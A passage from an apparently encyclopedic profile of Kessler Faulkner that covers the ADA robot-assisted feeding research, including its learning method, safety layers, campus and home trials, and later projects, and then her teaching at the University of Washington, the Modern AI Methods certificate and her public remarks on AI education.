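The list *x* describes the food's appearance, and θ̂ holds the weights the robot has learned for action *a*. The first term uses both to predict the action's chance of success. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. The matrix *A* summarises the foods on which the robot has already tried the action, and the bonus shrinks as the robot tries it on more foods like the current one. A larger α makes the robot experiment more.

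The force sensor provides more information when the fork touches the food. By then the robot has already chosen its action, but it can use the reading to improve later predictions. In a talk to the Seattle group AWIS, Kessler Faulkner gave the example of grapes and cherry tomatoes, according to *Robots at the Table*. The two foods produce similar force readings, so an action that has worked on one is worth trying on the other.

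In a second experiment, the robot made one attempt at each of the fourteen foods per round. It succeeded about half the time in the first round, reached roughly 80% by the eighth and passed 90% in the thirteenth. The team stopped after the first round above 90%, so that result could have been due to luck. Gordon and colleagues estimate that, at a minute per attempt, the robot could learn two to four new foods in a half-hour meal.

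### Safety and community researchers

In March 2024, the lab and a Cornell University group led by Tapomayukh Bhattacharjee, a former postdoc of Srinivasa's, demonstrated the wider system at the HRI conference in Boulder, Colorado. The demonstration won the Best Demo Award. The accompanying three-page paper, *An Adaptable, Safe, and Portable Robot-Assisted Feeding System* (2024), has fifteen authors. Gordon, Rajat Kumar Jenamani and Nanavati share first authorship, and Kessler Faulkner is fourteenth.

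The three design aims in the paper are safety, portability and user control. For portability, the system runs off a powered wheelchair's battery and needs no internet connection. No wires run from the fork to the rest of the robot, so none can snag. For user control, the app controls what happens next, and people can operate it with whatever they already use for their phone, such as voice commands or a chin-operated joystick.

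The robot has four layers of safety. The first is a utensil with a silicone tip and a holder that snaps under too much force, though the holder has never snapped in use. This protects people who cannot lean forward, for whom the Cornell group's method places food inside the mouth. The second is a force limit, above which the arm stops. In the version that the lab tested a few months later, the limit near the face was 1 newton, roughly the weight of a small apple. The third is a "watchdog" program, which checks the force sensor and the emergency stop button and keeps sending an all-clear message. The robot stops if the message does not arrive. The fourth is the emergency stop button itself, which is within the user's reach. When a user cannot move their head, a researcher sits nearby with a power switch.

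Two of the co-authors who made these choices were *community researchers*, disabled people who work with the academics from the first ideas to the published paper. Schrenk had taken part in pilot studies before he became a community researcher in 2021. The first long home test was planned for his house, but he died in 2023, some months before it. His friend Jonathan Ko, a patent attorney who also has quadriplegia, took over the role to honour his work.

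Schrenk and the lab listed things that go wrong at meals, from coughing fits to food falling off the fork, and he pointed out that users could fix many of them if the robot gave them the means. In a pilot session, a community researcher compared three mock-ups for choosing a bite: tapping any point on the picture, choosing among buttons for separate pieces, and choosing a type of food by name. Tapping gave the most control and became the default, although some people's assistive technology makes it hard to hit an arbitrary point. In the later campus study, a man who used voice control took a median of 22 seconds to select a bite, while those who used touch or a stylus took about 6.

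*Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots*, by Nanavati, Pascher and colleagues (2024), compares this approach with those of two other projects. Nanavati and Max Pascher are joint first authors, and Kessler Faulkner is fifth of nine. Nearly half of the user studies of physically assistive robots include nobody with the disability in question, partly because recruiting and transport are difficult. The authors recommend working closely with a few people throughout a project and bringing in more for particular studies. Through long partnerships, they learned things they would have missed in a single session, for example that a person's vocal strength changes from day to day and affects how well voice control works. They also asked what users get in return. The feeding team wrote a script to fill in a community researcher's mailing list and helped him find resources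 to appeal a refused insurance claim.

The team presented this paper at a 2024 workshop on assistive applications, accessibility and disability ethics (A3DE). Kessler Faulkner also took part in workshops on human-interactive robot learning in 2022 and 2023, which were closer to the subject of her doctorate. In November 2023 she gave a public lecture on the feeding work at a forum of the Northwest Regional Spinal Cord Injury System.

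### Six meals on campus

*Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, by Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues (2025), describes the largest test of ADA and was a finalist for best systems paper at that year's HRI conference. Kessler Faulkner is third of its eighteen authors, her highest position on any of the feeding papers. None of those papers identifies who did which part of the work.

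In the first of its two studies, Ko and five participants aged 42 to 62 each ate a meal they chose in a campus cafeteria, office or conference room. One researcher ate with them, another took notes, and a third watched the software. The usability grades come from a standard questionnaire on which C is average.

| Diner | Bites eaten | Median time per bite (min:s) | Successful pickups | Problems the diner solved | Researcher interventions | Usability |
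|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 15 | 2:26 | 79% | 8 | 1 | D |
| P2 | 24 | 1:10 | 65% | 2 | 10 | C |
| P3 | 31 | 1:00 | 69% | 7 | 7 | F |
| P4 | 30 | 1:10 | 88% | 22 | 3 | A+ |
| P5 | 23 | 1:15 | 79% | 5 | 1 | B+ |
| Ko | 14 | 1:41 | 78% | 3 | 2 | A |

Across all six meals, the robot picked up food on 137 of 182 attempts, or 75%. The team's target was 80%, the rate that users in an earlier study had considered good enough. That target is uncertain, because the earlier study's own figure was 70%. Nanavati and colleagues explain in an appendix that they reanalysed its data with a geometric mean instead of the ordinary average. A geometric mean is never higher than the ordinary average, so this could have raised the target only if they averaged the failure rates that people would accept, which would have dropped from 30% to 20%.

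The campus study barely tested the eleven human actions. Only one of them was among the seven actions in ADA's software. The other six were the three older skewering movements and versions of those three that tilt the fork back on the way up. The researchers also switched off the learning to make the robot more reliable, so it used a single fixed action for nearly the whole study. This caused problems during P3's meal. The robot picked up strawberries, which were very soft and kept sliding off, in only 4 of 17 attempts, but it succeeded in 27 of 28 attempts at everything else. P3 eventually asked the researchers to switch to a different action. In the 2023 experiment, strawberry halves had been among the foods with a success rate of at least 90%.

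Learning might not have improved these meals, though. The robot had needed eight to thirteen attempts per food in the laboratory, and the campus diners made only 18 to 45 attempts in total, across two to eight foods. Ko tried eight foods in 18 attempts. Learning is more likely to help someone who eats the same foods week after week.

The robot was slow. People without disabilities take 18 to 30 seconds per bite, and in a video of Schrenk's lunch, his caregiver had the next bite ready as soon as he finished chewing. Four of the five participants named speed as the first thing to improve. Even so, the diners generally rated the robot above their caregivers for independence and for control over what they ate next. All but P3 reported less mental effort than is typical in studies of assistive technology. P3 could already feed himself every food on his plate with a 3D-printed tool, which partly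 explains his F.

The software also changed during the study. P1 used the slowest version, while P4 and P5 used the software after two rounds of repairs and gave the highest grades of the five participants. Because only one or two people used each version, it is impossible to tell whether the repairs or personal preference explains the difference in grades.

The most worrying failure came during P3's meal, when the arm made an unexpectedly large swing and the emergency stop button did not register a researcher's press. A colleague had to shut down the control software. The arm made the same kind of swing at Ko's meal, but he pressed the button himself and it stopped at once. The team did not replace the button's worn adapter or program the robot to reject plans with large swings until after Ko's meal. Four of the five participants, and Ko, said they had felt confident of their safety.

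### Five days at home

In September 2024 the team took ADA to Ko's home in Seattle for a working week, and he ate ten meals with it. Ko could not sit up on consecutive days, so he alternated between bed and wheelchair, and the robot had to work in both. Kessler Faulkner was evidently there for at least part of the week, since OPB's *Think Out Loud* (2025) credits her with a photograph of Ko eating fruit in bed.

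Ko fed himself all ten meals, but often by steering the arm. The robot picked up at least 80% of bites by itself in five meals and delivered at least 80% by itself in six. Lighting caused much of the trouble. Reflections on Ko's forehead interfered with face detection until a caregiver put a cap on him, and at times he did not trust the robot to approach his eyes. He worked around this by changing the arm's resting position so that turning one joint brought the fork to his mouth. He could then deliver a bite by pressing one button, without face detection. Damage to the camera mount in transit had also left the fork slightly off-centre, which he corrected manually.

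These improvised solutions are the best evidence for the paper's main argument, that users can overcome many failures if they can adjust and control the robot. The researchers had not anticipated these solutions and admit they underestimated how often users would need such control. But users could not adjust everything; whatever Ko tried, the fork came towards him at eye level, when he wanted it to come from below.

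He had set five goals for the week and met three: eating in front of the television, eating alongside a caregiver, and eating while a caregiver did other work. He could not eat while working, because the robot needed his attention and he could not dictate while chewing. He still valued the control he had when eating with the robot. "It'll take me 3 times as long, but I'm not going to be frustrated", he said. An occupational therapist judged that his independence at meals had risen from "dependent" to "supervision", which means a caregiver stands by to help occasionally.

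His caregivers were more reserved. One said the robot had too many limits for the food he likes, and another said Ko is sometimes in a rush, which leaves no time to set it up. Ko thought it would be reasonable for them to skip the robot if setup took too long. Setup would matter in ordinary use, but that week researchers set ADA up and took test bites before every meal. Ko was also a co-author who had helped develop the system, and Nanavati and colleagues propose tests in other homes to address possible bias. Cost is another obstacle. They put the hardware at about $50,000, compared with $8,625 for Obi, a commercial tabletop feeding robot.

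### Later feeding research

More recent projects have continued to work on both the choice of movement and the user's control. *FEAST* (2025), from the Cornell lab that worked on the 2024 demonstration, focuses on letting people adapt a feeding robot to their own needs. Two community researchers each ate three meals with it at home, in three different situations, and an occupational therapist who was new to the system also tried it. All three were able to personalise it. In a separate comparison, it did better than a system that offered only a fixed set of adjustments. Testing with two people at home is a small advance on ADA's one, but it shows that Ko's experience was not unique.

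*SAVOR* (2025) addresses cases where food looks familiar but behaves differently under the fork, as strawberries did on campus. The system starts with common-sense assumptions about a food's physical properties and revises them using what the robot sees and feels. It then chooses a movement based on those properties and what each utensil can do. In tests on 20 single foods and 10 real dishes, it picked up bites more successfully than earlier methods.

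A third project changes the utensil instead. Earlier research found that people mostly stab, scoop or twirl their food. *Kiri-Spoon* (2025) accepts this finding but questions whether a robot should have to copy them with a fork made for human hands. It proposes a flexible sheet with cuts in it that can close around a piece of food, hold it and let it go.

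## Teaching at the University of Washington and public statements on AI

When her fellowship ended in 2024, Kessler Faulkner stayed at the University of Washington to teach. The Personal Robotics Lab lists her current job as lecturer. The university's Paul G. Allen School of Computer Science & Engineering calls her an instructor, which may describe her work rather than her formal rank. The eScience Institute, the university's data science centre, still lists her as a postdoctoral scholar working on the feeding robot, most likely because nobody has updated her profile since 2024.

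### Courses for four kinds of student

She had already taught during the fellowship. In spring 2023 she and Srinivasa ran an undergraduate course in autonomous robotics, according to the Allen School's *CSE 478* page for that quarter. Students write software that lets a small rally car called MuSHR, a Personal Robotics Lab project, work out where it is (*localization*), choose a route (*planning*), and steer and set its speed to follow that route (*control*). They test the software in simulation and then run it on a real car. In 2023 they worked in groups of three, and each project earned either "satisfactory" or "not yet". A group with a "not yet" could revise and resubmit its work.

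One of the course's three goals was for students to "develop standards for ethical behavior in robotics", and grades depended partly on written responses to four readings on the human and social effects of autonomous machines. A grade of 3.8 or higher, out of 4, required all four responses. A student who got every program working but wrote only two responses could meet the requirements for a 3.0 but not for a 3.4, the next grade listed. It is unclear how much of this was Kessler Faulkner's idea, because she and Srinivasa reused material from earlier instructors. A later Allen School page, for a quarter when Srinivasa taught the course with Abhishek Gupta, lists no ethics goal. Groups instead propose research ideas based on published papers and discuss, among other things, their broader impact.

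The Allen School schedule for 2026–27 lists the robotics course twice, once under Srinivasa and once under Kessler Faulkner alone. It also lists her as teaching three other courses. The school marks the whole schedule as tentative, so she may not have taught all of them.

One of the three is Machine Learning (CSE 416), a course for students from other departments. It covers several kinds of prediction, grouping and recommendation, "with a focus on an intuitive understanding", according to the Allen School's *CSE416* catalogue entry. The only prerequisites are a programming course and a course in statistics or probability.

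Deep Learning (CSE 493G1/599) covers a single family of methods, neural networks with many layers, in much more depth. Computer science undergraduates and master's students take it together. According to the Allen School's *CSE 493G1/599G1* page for winter 2026, when others taught the course, it starts with image classification, where a program identifies what a picture shows, and moves on to other tasks. Students build and train their own networks during the ten weeks.

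Her fourth course, Modern Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (CSE D 501), is for people who mostly have jobs already.

### The certificate in Modern AI Methods

CSE D 501 is the first part of the Graduate Certificate in Modern AI Methods, a part-time evening programme that the Allen School announced in May 2025 and started that autumn. The school designed it for working professionals in any industry and also accepts recent graduates. Applicants need a bachelor's degree in any subject and enough knowledge of mathematics and programming, which they can check with an online self-assessment. Kessler Faulkner told the school that people with a degree in computer science or computer engineering would probably do better in its Professional Master's Program.

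Students take one course per quarter, and each course is a prerequisite for the next. The topics below are from the Allen School's *Modern AI Methods Certificate Course Sequence*, and the instructors' names are from the tentative schedule.

| Quarter | Course | Main topics | Instructor listed for 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | D 501, Modern Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning | Broad introduction to methods, their drawbacks and AI ethics | Kessler Faulkner |
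| Winter | D 502, Computer Vision and Deep Learning | Recognising objects and tracking motion in images; training neural networks | Krishna |
| Spring | D 503, Natural Language Processing | Language models; interpreting, sorting and generating text | Zettlemoyer |
| Summer | D 504, Practical Design and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence | Team projects in language and vision | None listed |

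Classes meet in person one weekday evening a week, from 6:30 to 9:20, with no online option, according to the Allen School's *program overview*. The school estimates the workload at about 15 hours a week, including class, which comes to around 600 hours over four ten-week quarters. A course counts towards the certificate only if the student earns a grade of at least 2.7. The courses run in a yearly cycle, so anyone who misses one will probably wait a year to take it. The school gives students two years to finish.

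The certificate is "stackable", meaning students can count it towards a master's degree in either AI and machine learning for engineering or multidisciplinary engineering.

Kessler Faulkner is also a program manager and academic advisor for the certificate, along with Kate Gayle, according to the Allen School's *Incoming Modern AI Methods Certificate Students*, a guide for people starting in autumn 2026. Prospective students can meet them at online information sessions. Admitted students meet them at a compulsory orientation, hear from them when registration opens and consult one of them before changing how they are graded in a course. If the schedule held, Kessler Faulkner was both an advisor and the first instructor for students who started in autumn 2026.

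### What the first course covers

D 501 may include regression, classification, clustering, recommender systems and neural networks. Regression predicts a number, such as the price of a house. Classification assigns items to categories, as CLEAR does when it labels a teacher's feedback correct or incorrect. Clustering groups similar items without predefined categories, as the feeding team did with its recorded bites.

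The course also covers the pitfalls of these methods, and two common ones appear in the feeding research. One is that a clustering method such as *k*-medoids returns as many groups as the user asks for, whether or not the data fall into that many. The other is using the same trials both to pick the best option and to measure its success, as in the fork experiment.

Bias and fairness are the course's main ethical topics. Here, a model is biased if its results are systematically worse or less favourable for some people without good reason. This can happen even when the program works exactly as its designers intended. For example, a hiring model that learns from a company's past decisions may reproduce the prejudices of the managers who made them.

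Fairness is harder to define, because reasonable definitions can conflict. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bank has 100 loan applicants from each of two groups, and that 50 people in one group and 20 in the other would repay. A model that predicted repayment perfectly would approve 50 and 20. This is fair if fairness means equal error rates, since the model makes no errors, but unfair if it means equal approval rates. To equalise approval rates, the bank would have to turn down people who would repay or lend to people who would not. More data or a better algorithm can't settle this, since the model is already perfect, so somebody has to decide which kind of fairness matters more for the loan.

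Four take-home assignments count for 20% of the grade each, and a midterm and a final exam count for 10% each, according to the University of Washington course site, which appears to date from the first offering in autumn 2025. Students may use AI tools, such as the university's version of Copilot, on the assignments, but using AI without citing it counts as academic misconduct.

The same rule warns that AI results "can be biased and inaccurate" and makes students responsible for checking whatever they use. It also tells them to be careful about what they type into AI tools, because many tools keep and reuse it. The rule shows how the course works, but it can't be taken as Kessler Faulkner's personal opinion of AI because some of it may be standard university wording.

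The rule is also stricter than it first looks, because the course requires all final answers to be the student's own work. That presumably rules out handing in an AI's solution, even with a citation. But many cases remain unclear, such as an answer that a student drafts and an AI tool corrects. If students cite such help honestly, the person marking the assignment can see it. The exams provide some independent check on what students have learned, but they count for only 20% of the grade, so they can't do much to offset misleading assignment marks.

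### What she has said about AI

Kessler Faulkner made her fullest public comments on AI in general in May 2025, when GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reported on the new certificate. She argued that understanding modern AI methods and being able to apply them correctly and fairly would help many people at work. She said that "most people are only consumers of AI tools" at present.

She distinguished between being able to use AI and understanding how the models work. She said the certificate covers both, including "the algorithms behind the tools and their limitations". Students also learn how to handle large amounts of data and when a particular kind of AI is suitable. She said the foundations are worth teaching because they can make students more productive now, and because they make it easier to learn new technologies later.

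Her second reason is stronger. Instructions for a particular tool go out of date when its maker changes it, but regression and clustering are decades old and still in use. A student who learns why a model can do well on its training data and badly on other data can ask whether a tool released after the course has that weakness.

The case for the career benefit is weaker. She called background knowledge "a real differentiating factor" but gave no figures on jobs or pay, and she was helping to launch a programme that the school funds through student fees. The first students began only in autumn 2025, so there was no record yet of how they had fared.

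Understanding an algorithm also reveals only some of its limitations. The feeding team learned that soft strawberries would slide off the fork by serving lunch, and could not have predicted it from a formula. The certificate allows for this kind of learning, since its last course consists of projects in which students have to make something work, but people will learn most of what they need to know about the limits of a particular AI product by testing it on their own tasks.

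Kessler Faulkner also told GeekWire that the school wanted to make these skills "accessible to people without a computing degree". The certificate opens graduate courses to such people, but they need a bachelor's degree and some mathematics and programming, and must pay the fees and attend class in Seattle one evening a week. Only enrolled students can access the course material. People who use AI tools but have never written a program, probably a much larger group, would have to start elsewhere.

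In the abstract of her 2023 talk, Kessler Faulkner said that both robots and people can benefit when robots adapt to those around them. She described her approach to the feeding project as "a similar lens" to her earlier work, with real teachers and information that may be wrong. The robot's user and the student in D 501 both have to decide how far to rely on a source that is sometimes mistaken, though she has not drawn that comparison herself. Her comments to GeekWire do not mention her research.

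She has no known public statements on catastrophic AI risk, the alignment of advanced AI systems with human intentions, or AI regulation. She was not among the five university researchers who discussed recent AI security incidents in UW News' *Q&A* (2026).
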